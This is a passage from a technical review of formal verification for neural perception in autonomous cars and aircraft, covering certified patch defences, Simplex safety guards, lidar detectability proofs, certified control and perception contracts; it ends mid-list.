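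| Images | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object | Clean images with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs) | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| MS COCO (everyday photographs) | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

An attacker would most naturally put the patch on the object, such as on a pedestrian's shirt, but the theorem covers only about one driving object in fifty against patches placed this way. The criterion is strict, since an object counts only if no position of the patch could hide it. Also, 44.6% of the objects in KITTI are smaller than the patch, which could cover them completely.

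A better base detector would hardly help, because the small network limits the rates. Even with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, the KITTI rates are 32.0%, 11.1% and 2.1%. A distant patch barely reaches the windows that cover the object, so the 30.6% rate for distant patches probably reflects how few objects the small network marks clearly even without an attack. Lowering its threshold would certify more objects but raise more false alerts. At 20 frames a second, the current false-alert rate of 1.7% would already mean more than 1,200 false alerts an hour.

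### Larger patches and later work

These rates are for a single patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of the image. A real sticker takes up more of the image as the car gets closer. One that is 32 pixels wide at 20 metres is 64 pixels wide at 10 metres, which the certificate doesn't cover. *AdvScene* (2026) tested patch attacks on driving scenes recorded by Waymo and found that the attacks' effect changes with distance, scale and viewpoint. Larger patches generally succeeded more often. An engineer would therefore have to certify an object for the range of patch sizes that the car sees as it approaches.

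ObjectSeeker, a later certified defence, removes the need to know the patch's size, shape or position in advance. It masks parts of the image so that at least one masked version hides the whole patch, then runs an ordinary detector on the masked images. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it raised certified rates by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier work and lowered ordinary performance by about 1%. The certificate applies only to a stated range of attacks. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defences for driving detectors, describes current detectors as vulnerable to stickers on objects and to semi-transparent patterns projected onto them. A projected pattern can cover a whole object, so a proof about a small opaque patch would not apply to it.

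## Can a verified classical detector guard a neural one?

A classical detector finds obstacles by explicit geometric rules instead of a trained network, so engineers can prove which obstacles it will find. If it runs beside a neural detector and can apply the brakes, it can prevent collisions with stationary obstacles that the neural detector misses. The proof assumes a working lidar, air clear enough for the lidar's beams, and a speed low enough for the car to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. A 2026 design gives the classical detector the neural network's lane estimates. This reduces needless braking, but the guarantee then depends on those estimates being correct.

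### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed for control systems, runs a complex controller and a simple, verified one in parallel. The complex controller normally controls the system, but the simple one takes over before the system reaches a state from which it could no longer be kept safe.

Suppose a car's simple controller can only brake, at 6 m/s². The car needs 8.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so the simple controller must take over from the complex one while at least 8.3 metres remain before the wall. Until then, the complex controller can output anything without causing a crash. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a second one that follows the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft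 within the limits of that simpler design.

The idea is still current. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds its protection during operation on Simplex.

Standard Simplex doesn't protect against perception errors, though, because both controllers use the same description of the scene. If the van is missing from it, both compute commands for an empty road. The guard therefore needs its own perception, which has to be simple enough to verify.

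### Why existence and distance are enough

A guard that only has to avoid collisions needs much less information than a planner. Let x be the car's position at some moment and O₁, …, O_M the areas that the M obstacles occupy. Write 1[…] for a term that is 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The car hits nothing if the following product is 1:

1[x ∉ O₁] · 1[x ∉ O₂] · … · 1[x ∉ O_M] = 1[x ∉ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M].

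The right-hand side contains only the total occupied area. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues use this identity to show that collision avoidance doesn't require knowing what an obstacle is or where one obstacle ends and the next begins. A planner still benefits from knowing the class, because it helps predict how an obstacle such as a cyclist or a dustbin will move, if at all.

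The guard can also ignore an obstacle's height, unless the car could pass underneath, and anything completely hidden behind a nearer obstacle. Underestimating a distance only makes the car brake too early, but overestimating it is dangerous, so overestimates need a proven or assumed limit. Each obstacle then reduces to a line on the road, at its nearest point, that the car must not cross.

Missed obstacles are also the recurring error in fatal crashes. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in the car's path. In the fourth, the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her, a mistake a guard can't make if it doesn't classify objects.

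### How the algorithm tells an obstacle from the road

A lidar measures how far each of its laser beams travels before something reflects it. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so at every angle of rotation it records a column of points, running from the road near the car outwards and upwards. Bansal and colleagues analysed Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm whose first step, ground removal, classifies each point as road or not.

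Suppose the lidar sits 2 metres above the road and a box stands 20 metres ahead. A beam pointing 6° below the horizontal hits the road at 19.0 metres. The next beam up, at 5.5°, hits the box 7 centimetres above the road. The one above that, at 5°, is 25 centimetres above the road when it has travelled 20 metres forward.

The algorithm computes the slope of the line from each point to the next. The slope from the road to the first point on the box is about 4°, no steeper than a gentle ramp. If the box is 30 centimetres tall, the 5° beam also hits it, directly above the previous point, and the slope jumps to 90°. When the slope jumps by more than 10°, the algorithm marks the point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle. If the box is only 10 centimetres tall, the 5° beam passes over it, the slope never jumps by more than 10°, and the algorithm treats the box as road.

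On a level road, two points on an obstacle's vertical face are always enough to detect it. Let α be the slope from the last road point to the first point on the obstacle. The slope first jumps by α and then by 90° − α, and at least one of these jumps is 45° or more. Any threshold below 45° therefore detects the obstacle.

The beams spread out with distance, so the height needed for detection grows. The exact minimum goes up and down as one beam after another rises past the top of the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues therefore draw a straight line above all these values, which gives the detectability condition

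y ≥ ax + b,

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b follow from the lidar's mounting height and beam angles. They also derive versions for sloping obstacles, sloping roads, small errors in the measured range, and obstacles that don't touch the ground, such as the body of a car 27 centimetres above it. For the 64-beam lidar on Waymo's cars, the exact minimum height stayed below half a metre throughout the 75-metre range in the cases they plotted.

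### What the condition takes for granted

The guarantee holds only if every beam that hits something solid within range produces a recorded return. Rain, fog, smoke and dust can prevent this, as can surfaces that are extremely absorbent, reflective or transparent.

The obstacle must also be too wide to fit between two neighbouring measurements. On Waymo's lidar, these are 0.136° apart, so the minimum width at 75 metres is just under 18 centimetres. A post 10 centimetres wide is wide enough only within about 42 metres.

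Finally, at least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of Waymo's main lidar reaches the road 6.7 metres away, so other sensors have to cover anything closer.

Another gap is that the proof covers only the ground removal step of Depth Clustering. The guard also runs the later steps, which group the obstacle points into boxes and filter out false detections. One of these steps could in principle discard a real obstacle that ground removal had marked correctly.

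### The test on real recordings

Bansal and colleagues ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes, chosen at random from Waymo's public recordings. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled road users. Of these, 93,030 were outside the lidar's blind zone, and 7,565 of those were on a possible collision course with the car. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of the 7,565 as detected. A road user counted as detected if boxes covered at least 75% of the side facing the car and overestimated its distance by no more than 10 centimetres plus 5%.

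The team inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing. In 153 cases, they judged Waymo's label to be larger than the object or misplaced. The remaining ten were consecutive views of one vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes.

This is good evidence that the geometry works on a real sensor, although the people who wrote the proof also judged that none of the 163 was a miss. The 7,565 cases come from only 16 scenes, so they are far from independent. Even if the scenes are independent of each other, finding no failures in 16 means the share of scenes with a failure could still be up to 17%, at 95% confidence. The evaluation also counts only misses, so a detector that marked the whole road as an obstacle would also have had no misses.

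### From detection range to a speed limit

If the guard is certain to find an obstacle within a distance D, the car must be able to stop in that distance. At speed v it first travels vL during the delay L before the brakes act, and then v²/(2a) while braking at deceleration a (no longer the slope in the detectability condition). Setting the total equal to D and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

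v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

With D = 40 metres, a = 6 m/s² and L = 0.5 seconds, this is √(9 + 480) − 3, or about 19 m/s (69 km/h). The car covers 9.6 metres before the brakes act and 30.4 metres while braking.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a guard around this limit. It takes the smaller of the lidar's range and the distance at which y ≥ ax + b still holds, then subtracts a safety margin. The paper leaves it to regulation to set the height below which the car need not stop for an obstacle.

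The detectability condition can greatly reduce the speed limit. In the team's simulator, the lidar had 32 beams and a range of 100 metres, and the obstacle was the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. The speed limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. Solving the formula for distance at that speed shows that detection is certain only up to about 21 metres. If it were certain over the full 100 metres, the limit would be about 39 m/s.

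This calculation assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds. In the team's measurements, the worst case was 0.038 seconds for detection and 0.010 seconds for the code that handles faults. Including both delays lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s, and adding a wait of up to 0.1 seconds for the next turn of a typical lidar lowers it to 16.7 m/s.

Weather matters more. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A 75-metre lidar would reach 7.5 metres in haze, limiting the car to 7 m/s (25 km/h) with the braking and delay from the first example. In dense fog the range would be 75 centimetres. The lowest beam would not reach the road, so the proof would no longer apply.

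The achievable deceleration *a* also depends on the road surface. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the 19 m/s limit drops to 14 m/s. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) deals with this for air taxis. The control system keeps estimating the deceleration the aircraft can achieve, and the guard adjusts the speed limit to match. A fixed deceleration value would have to be low enough for the worst conditions.

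### Perception Simplex

In Perception Simplex, Baidu's Apollo software drives the car and Depth Clustering runs beside it. Whenever either produces new detections, the guard goes through the obstacles that Depth Clustering has found:

1. If Apollo's detections cover the obstacle at about the right distance, the guard does nothing.
2. If they don't, the guard checks whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car can stop.
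3. If they could, it brakes to a standstill.

This would have helped in the braking example, where the network estimated 28 metres to a van that was 21 metres away. With the tolerance from the Waymo test, the guard would accept an overestimate of up to 1.15 metres at that distance. The network's overestimate was 7 metres, so the guard would count the van as missed and brake.

The team tested the guard in the LGSVL driving simulator with a vehicle standing in the car's path. They combined eight starting speeds, from 5 to 40 m/s, with ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres, and ran every combination ten times in each of three configurations, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first configuration, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked from the start of the run, the best possible response. In the third, the team deleted the obstacle from Apollo's detections and left the guard to respond.

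Below 17.71 m/s, the guard's outcomes matched those of braking from the start. Some collisions were unavoidable in either case, since a car at 15 m/s can't stop within 10 metres. Above 17.71 m/s, the guarded car crashed more often than the car that braked immediately. The runs confirm the formula and the override logic, but deleting an obstacle in software doesn't test whether a lidar would detect it in wet weather.

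The guard also intervenes only for missed obstacles. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps into the road. The guard brakes until Apollo detects the deer, then releases the brakes even if the car goes on to hit it, because Apollo may be avoiding a worse crash and the guard can't evaluate that decision. The guard therefore doesn't correct mistakes that Apollo's planner makes about detected obstacles.

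### Letting the guard use the network's lanes

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may stop for a car parked beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by giving the guard the neural network's estimates of the lane boundaries. The guard still brakes for an obstacle the network missed in the vehicle's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further to the side.

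They tested the design in the CARLA simulator, in clear weather with no other traffic. The driving network was TransFuser++, which maps camera images and lidar data directly to driving commands. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each entry below covers ten runs.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane | Average time for completed routes |
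|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was beside the lane, no car crashed, and the lane estimates raised the number of completed routes from one to seven. When the obstacle was in the lane, both guarded cars stopped every time and did not drive on, because the test ended once the car stood still.

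Before overriding, the guard can also send the planner the missed obstacle's location as a constraint. The planner can then plan a new path, which the guard checks. TransFuser++ can't accept such constraints, so the team tested this separately with a planner in nuPlan, another driving simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

### Which neural outputs may the guard use?

Safety standards normally keep unverified outputs out of the safety layer, and Bansal and colleagues set out when an exception is acceptable. They draw the pipeline as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault in the first can spread to the second. A function is upstream of the neural detector if a chain of arrows leads from it to the detector, downstream if a chain leads from the detector to it, and independent if neither chain exists.

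The guard must not use upstream outputs. If a preprocessing step wrongly deletes the lidar points on a van, the neural detector misses the van. A guard that works from the raw lidar data still finds it and brakes, but a guard that uses the preprocessed data misses it too, so one fault makes both fail. The paper also excludes downstream outputs, because using them would create a loop in the graph, which the analysis doesn't cover.

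Lane estimates count as independent, and for such outputs the paper proves that

P(unsafe result | lanes correct, obstacle missed) = 0.

With correct lanes, the guard puts the van in the right lane and brakes, just as it would have done in Perception Simplex.

The paper also compares the designs when both outputs are wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the result unsafe by itself, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so without a guard, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the guard. The probability of an unsafe result is then

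- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no guard.

For f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, these are 10%, 46% and 82%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but whether it is depends on f₃. If the lane error places the van in the next lane when it is actually in the car's lane, the guard only releases the throttle. For errors like that, f₃ is close to 1, and the guarded car is hardly safer than the unguarded one.

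### Lanes and obstacles from one network

The definition of independence rules out a chain of arrows between the lane output and the obstacle output, but it allows them to have a common cause. TransFuser++ is a single network that produces both outputs from the same images and lidar data. The paper states that the two are independent in this network, which its definition permits because neither output feeds the other. But two heads of one network can share a backbone. If low sun distorts the backbone's features, the network may fail to detect the van and misplace the lane boundary in the same frame.

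A shared backbone is upstream of the obstacle detector, so the paper's rule forbids the guard from using the backbone's features. The lane estimate is computed from those features, however, so a backbone fault can still reach the guard through the lanes. The theorem remains true because it assumes the lanes are correct, but that assumption may fail in exactly the frames where the guard has to act. How often this happens can't be read from the graph and has to be measured.

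The experiments don't measure the effect of errors in the lane estimates. The team assumed these estimates were correct in every scenario, and replaying recorded commands imitates a missed obstacle without disturbing them.

Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption of correct lanes by arguing that a car needs them anyway, because without them it could drift into oncoming traffic whatever the guard does. They compare the assumption to the usual one that the brakes work, and they consider lane detection a comparatively mature task. They also point out that Perception Simplex never gave a guarantee when the detected lanes were wrong, so the formal guarantee covers the same cases as before.

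The formal point is correct, but the comparison with brakes is less convincing, because low sun doesn't make brakes fail at the moment the detector misses a van. On a straight road, a lane boundary that is half a metre off may do no harm for several seconds, yet the same error could be enough to place a van in the wrong lane. Perception Simplex ignores lanes, so it would have stopped for that van. The paper's claim that the new design adds no failure modes therefore holds for the formal guarantee but not for the car. Taking the lanes from a separate network with its own camera would make the two less likely to fail together, though low sun could still affect both cameras.

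### Moving obstacles and failed sensors

Both designs guarantee safety only for stationary obstacles. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away, which leave the car more room to stop, and conclude that it applies directly to motorways with separated carriageways. But a car that cuts in from the next lane can appear well inside the stopping distance. The 64 km/h limit from the earlier simulations is also too low for most motorway traffic, although a lidar with more beams would raise it. The restriction to stationary obstacles is more serious in town. The pedestrian in Tempe was crossing the road, so the theorem wouldn't have covered her, although a guard that detected her might have braked in time to help.

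The team also assumes that no sensor fails and leaves such failures to other methods. In the CARLA tests, the network and the guard both depend on lidar, so a dirty or broken lidar sensor could affect both.

### Making the complex system supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues doubt that a guard with its own simple perception can ever be enough. They argue that it can't be verifiable, tolerant (it doesn't intervene without need) and sensitive (it prevents collisions across typical conditions) all at once. In their example, falling snow fills the lidar data with nearby points. If the guard brakes only when at least 10% of the points are close, it will miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer. If the threshold is low enough to catch the motorcycle, the snow may trigger it. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles would solve this, but it would also need to be verified.

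Their alternative, certified control, leaves the difficult perception to the complex main controller, which must submit a certificate with each action it proposes. The certificate contains selected sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. A small checker approves the action only if this evidence is sufficient. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which to include but can't alter or invent any.

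A lidar return from a distant point shows that nothing blocked the beam on the way there. Enough such returns, spread densely across the path ahead, show that the path contains no obstacle above a certain size. In snow, the controller can omit returns from snowflakes and submit a certificate made up of returns from beams that passed between them. Omitting the returns from a van would leave a gap in the certificate, because the beams that hit the van never reached the road behind it.

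Checking such a certificate takes much less code than interpreting the scene, which matters because verifying code is laborious. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, a verified operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, which needed some 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. They formally verified a lidar certificate and tried the architecture on a race car.

Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, describe a fuller certificate, in which the controller groups the lidar points into objects. The checker tests that neighbouring points in an object are close together and move at similar speeds, and that points labelled as road lie at road height. It also tests that every cell of a grid in front of the car contains a point, and that no object is within stopping distance. In a simulation modelled on the Tempe crash, the controller identified the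 bicycle correctly, but the bicycle was too close for the car's speed, so the stopping-distance test failed and the checker called for emergency braking.

The checks can also fail on a safe road. When a surface is steeply angled to the beams, neighbouring points on it may be far apart, and the checker may reject a correctly identified object. Guajardo and colleagues also don't yet allow for sensor noise or missing points. Missing points are a problem for the grid test, which accepts "infinitely far" as a reading where a beam meets only sky. Fog or a very dark surface can also absorb a beam so that nothing returns. If the sensor signs that as infinitely far, the certificate contains false evidence of a clear path.

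Certificates can also work for cameras if the object's shape is simple enough. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, tested this on German shunting signs, where mistaking a stop sign for a "track free" sign could cause an accident. The signs they chose all show two semicircles and differ in the angle of the semicircles. When the neural detector reports a sign, it sends the image and bounding box to the checker, which looks for two similar shapes within 18° of the expected angle.

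On 28,283 artificially composed images, the checker cut false detections from 4,597 to 2 for one detector, from 3,545 to 3 for another, and from 5,944 to 0 for a third. Each check took 0.7 milliseconds. The checker also rejected 10–15% of the correct detections, and the share of signs found fell from 52–61% to 47–52%. Roßbach and Leuschel haven't yet verified the checker's code.

The sign checker examines only signs that the detector has reported, so it can't catch a stop sign that the detector missed. Roßbach and Leuschel rely on other measures for missed signs, such as systematic testing. With the lidar certificate, by contrast, the car may continue only if the controller proves that the path is clear, so it brakes if evidence is missing.

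## How can contracts divide a pipeline into parts that are checked separately?

A contract lets engineers prove that the car is safe as long as perception errors stay within stated limits, and check separately whether the perception network meets those limits. They can often complete the proof because the controller and the vehicle model are small. The perception check has to cover a camera and a large network in every scene the car will encounter, so researchers usually rely on samples and monitors instead of a proof. The contract still helps because it replaces a requirement on images with a requirement on a few numbers that engineers can test.

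### The rule and its unproved premise

Let M₁ be the controller together with the vehicle, M₂ the camera together with the perception network, and P the safety property. A is an assumption about the values that perception reports. The assume-guarantee rule has two premises:

1. M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds.
2. M₂ satisfies A.

If both are true, the combined system satisfies P.

To see why, take any run of the whole system. Whatever perception does in that run is something M₂ can do, so A holds by the second premise. Because A holds, the first premise guarantees that the run of the controller and vehicle satisfies P. The proofs that split one network into pieces used the same rule, with a range of neuron values as A.

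A model checker, which explores every state of a finite model, can often establish the first premise. The second is harder to establish. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) say that checking it formally is infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely.

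*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* gives the example of a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes and vehicle is that the car stops within three seconds when the network outputs "red". This contract meets the requirement only if the network outputs "red" for every red light. The paper proposes proving this for regions around clusters of similar training images, with a monitor for images outside those regions. The proof therefore covers only red lights that look much like those in the training images.

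The rule must also handle a loop, because the camera's images depend on where the controller has steered the car. A lane detector may be accurate only while the car is in its lane, and the car may stay in its lane only while the detector is accurate. Both properties can be proved without circular reasoning by arguing one time step at a time, with each step relying only on earlier ones. The car starts in its lane, so the first estimate is accurate, so the car is still in its lane at the next step, and so on.

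### Working backwards from the brakes

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s towards a stationary van. The brakes act 0.2 seconds after the controller commands braking, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². It covers 3 metres during the delay and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 21.75 metres to stop.

The controller starts braking at the first estimate of 25 metres or less and keeps braking until the car has stopped. If perception overestimates the distance by e metres, the estimate reaches 25 when the van is really 25 − e metres away. The car stops in time if 25 − e is at least 21.75, so the contract for perception is

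estimated distance − true distance ≤ 3.25 m.

An overestimate of 7 metres, as in the first braking example, would break this contract. A missed van would also break it, because the controller would have no estimate to act on.

There is no limit on underestimates. If perception reports the van 10 metres too close, the car brakes at 35 metres and stops 13.25 metres short of it. The early stop is uncomfortable but can't cause a collision with the van. It could endanger a driver following closely, so a property P that included the traffic behind would need a limit on underestimates too.

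The calculation assumes that estimates arrive continuously. At 20 frames a second, the car travels 0.75 metres between frames, so the permitted overestimate falls to 2.5 metres.

The limit also depends heavily on speed and on the road. If we ignore the gap between frames, the limit at speed v is 25 − 0.2v − v²/12 metres, which gives 14.7 metres at 10 m/s but only 0.5 metres at 16 m/s. The contract is reliable only if its assumptions about braking are correct. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 5 m/s², a car at 15 m/s needs 25.5 metres to stop, and even perfect perception wouldn't be enough.

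This argument does not involve pixels. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also writes the estimate as the true value plus an error, so the safety proof needs only a bound on the error. The paper notes that a hand-picked bound gives no formal guarantee. Its own bounds are statistical, so they hold with a stated probability.

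### The weakest assumption

The 3.25-metre contract is stricter than necessary. An estimate of 90 metres when the van is 60 metres away breaks the contract but doesn't endanger the car. With this controller, the car stays safe as long as at least one estimate is 25 metres or less before the van is 21.75 metres away. This is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, because any perception system that violates it can cause a crash.

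Păsăreanu and colleagues compute such assumptions automatically for systems with finitely many states. Their method never looks at the network:

1. Model the controller and vehicle as a state machine, and let perception report any value at any time.
2. Mark the states that violate P as errors.
3. Work backwards, marking every state from which the vehicle can reach an error before perception reports again.
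4. Forbid each report that leads to a marked state. If several situations look the same from the reports so far, forbid a report that is unsafe in any of them.

The sequences of reports that remain are the weakest assumption.

They applied the method to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses camera images of a taxiway to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. They first confirmed that the system is safe with perfect perception, which rules out faults in the controller. For the main analysis, they divided the heading into three ranges and varied the number of position ranges.

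| Position ranges | States in the controller and aircraft model | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

The assumption stays small because it only has to distinguish situations that require different restrictions on the reports. TaxiNet's size doesn't matter because the method uses only the network's possible outputs.

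Păsăreanu and colleagues also extract simpler requirements for testing. For example, in the version with three position ranges, an aircraft that is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the centreline and points more than about 12 degrees further right must turn left. Three of the nine possible reports make the controller turn left, and the requirement accepts any of them. One of the three wrongly places the aircraft near the centreline, but this error is harmless because the controller still turns left.

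The paper gives error rates for TaxiNet from 11,108 images. If position and heading errors are independent, as the paper's model assumes, the network reports exactly the right pair of ranges in this situation only 31% of the time, but it reports one of the three acceptable pairs 74% of the time. A test of plain accuracy, which lacks this tolerance, would therefore count many harmless reports as failures. The other reports, about a quarter of the total, would send the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far.

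### Monitoring without the true position

A monitor can't check the 3.25-metre contract directly while the car is driving, because the car has no true distance to compare its estimates with. Suppose perception always places the van 7 metres too far away. At 15 m/s and 20 frames a second, the estimates still fall by the correct 0.75 metres per frame, so a monitor that compares this change with the car's speed detects no error.

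Another sensor can sometimes supply the true value. When no such sensor is available, Păsăreanu and colleagues compute a second assumption that refers only to the estimates. A monitor can check this assumption while the system runs and stop the aircraft when an estimate would violate it. They confirmed with a separate model checker that the modelled aircraft never violates either safety property while this monitor is active.

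The monitor can do this because it has information that was missing in the example of the van. It assumes that the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and that each command moves it exactly as the model predicts. Since the reports determine the commands and the commands determine the position, the monitor in effect tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning and rejects any report that would lead to a dangerous command. With three position ranges, the monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can safely be in.

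If a gust or a slippery surface moves the aircraft differently, the tracked position is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. The aircraft would have little need for a camera if engineers could predict its position this reliably from its commands. A more realistic model would allow several outcomes for each command, but the monitor would then have to reject every report that is unsafe in any position the aircraft might be in. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that in some systems no assumption about the estimates alone is enough to guarantee safety.

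The monitor also stops the aircraft often. In the analysis, the probability that the monitor has stopped the aircraft approaches 1 as taxiing continues, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

### Building a contract from data

The weakest assumption describes what the controller can tolerate, whatever network supplies the estimates. A perception contract also has to describe a particular network. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map M that assigns a set of possible estimates M(x) to each true state x. It must meet two conditions:

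- **Conformance:** in every state x and every environment under consideration, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system satisfies P even if perception may return any value in M(x).

Making M(x) larger makes conformance easier to satisfy, because more estimates fall inside it, but makes correctness harder to prove. In the braking example, suppose that in clear weather the network's estimates lie between 0.9 and 1.1 times the true distance. When the van is 21.75 metres away, the estimate is at most 23.9 metres, so the car has started to brake in time. In fog the upper factor might be 1.2, which allows an estimate of 26.1 metres at the same distance, and the proof fails.

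Li and colleagues build M by sampling states and environments, running the perception system on them and fitting two functions. One predicts the typical estimate for each state. The other gives a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the samples. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to decide how many samples to take. For the true share to fall short of the measured share by at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples is

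n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is about 23,000 samples. To reach 95% conformance, the engineer would fit the radius to contain 96% of them.

Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are seen, whereas this algorithm fits the contract to them. An engineer should therefore measure conformance again on fresh samples. A more basic problem is that the safety theorem requires conformance in every state and environment, so 95% is not enough. At 20 frames a second, a 5% failure rate would put an average of one frame per second outside the contract.

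If the safety proof fails, the algorithm divides the environments and initial states into smaller sets and fits a new contract to each. In the braking example, it would separate fog from clear weather and prove the property only for clear weather. The algorithm returns a list of conditions in which the system is safe, provided the perception system conforms to the contract.

Li and colleagues tried this on a drone that flies through a series of gates and on an aircraft that lands using a camera, starting 2,300 metres from touchdown. Both perception systems combine neural networks with conventional algorithms and are well beyond what network verifiers can handle. For each system, they found a set of conditions under which the fitted contract was enough to prove the requirement. In the landing case, they also found conditions that can make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

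The contract has to hold in every state the aircraft can reach, but those states depend on the contract. To avoid this circularity, Li and colleagues start from a very rough set that is certain to contain every reachable state. The proof over this set can then show that the aircraft stays within a much narrower region.

### Correcting an estimate with its contract

A perception contract maps the true state to possible estimates, but the car has only an estimate, not the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns the reverse map from data. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use this reverse map to correct the estimates while the car drives.

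For an estimate y, let M⁻¹(y) be the set of true states in which the contract M allows y. If the network conforms to M, the true state must be in this set. The correction picks the riskiest state in the set and gives the controller the estimate that perfect perception would produce in that state.

The fog contract allows estimates between 0.9 and 1.2 times the true distance. If the network estimates 27 metres, the van is between 27/1.2 = 22.5 and 27/0.9 = 30 metres away. The corrected controller uses the riskiest of these distances, 22.5 metres, and brakes, whereas the uncorrected controller would have waited for an estimate of 25. With this correction, the car starts braking by the time the van is 25 metres away, even at the largest overestimate. The drawback is that the car may brake when the van is still 33 metres away if the network underestimates.

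Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe under three conditions:

- The controller is safe with perfect perception.
- The network conforms to the contract.
- Any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one.

The last condition suits braking, because braking that avoids a van 22 metres away also avoids one 30 metres away. It is harder to apply to steering. If a car might be near either edge of its lane, the two positions are equally risky when risk is measured by distance from the lane centre, but they require steering in opposite directions.

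The team tested the correction in the CARLA simulator on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. The car's perception used a depth camera and two networks, YOLOv8n for vehicles and LaneNet for lane markings. The team combined three road shapes, six weather settings and three controllers into 54 scenarios. Five of the weather settings were deliberately severe, with fog and rain.

| Perception | Safe scenarios, out of 54 |
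|---|---|
| Perfect | 54 |
| Networks alone | 9 |
| Networks with correction | 42 |

The networks alone were safe only in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) safe, and the car took 2.8% longer on average to finish them than it would have with perfect perception. This small delay suggests that the correction doesn't work just by making the car drive very slowly. The 73% applies to weather chosen to make the networks fail.

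To build the reversed contract, Miao and colleagues used about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates to train a small Bayesian neural network, which produces a spread of possible answers instead of one. The theorem's main condition, that the true state falls inside the predicted set, held for 91.2% of samples in driving data the network had not been trained on. They found violations of this condition in all 12 scenarios that the correction failed to recover, and they attribute the failures to these violations.

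The choice of controller also seems to matter. Of the 12 failures, nine involved one controller and three involved another. The third controller had none on the same roads in the same weather. All three regulate speed in the same way and differ only in how they steer. This is consistent with the correction being less dependable for steering than for braking, although the experiment doesn't separate the two.

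### Joining proofs from different tools

Different tools suit the two halves of a contract. A network verifier can analyse a small controller network but can't reason about motion over unlimited time. An interactive theorem prover, in which a person writes a proof and a program checks every step, can handle the motion but not thousands of neuron weights. Daggitt and colleagues connect the two tools with a language called Vehicle.

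They write a system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S the ordinary software around it and W the physical world. To show that the whole system has a safety property Φ, they choose a property ψ of the network and prove two statements:

- ψ(N), with a network verifier.
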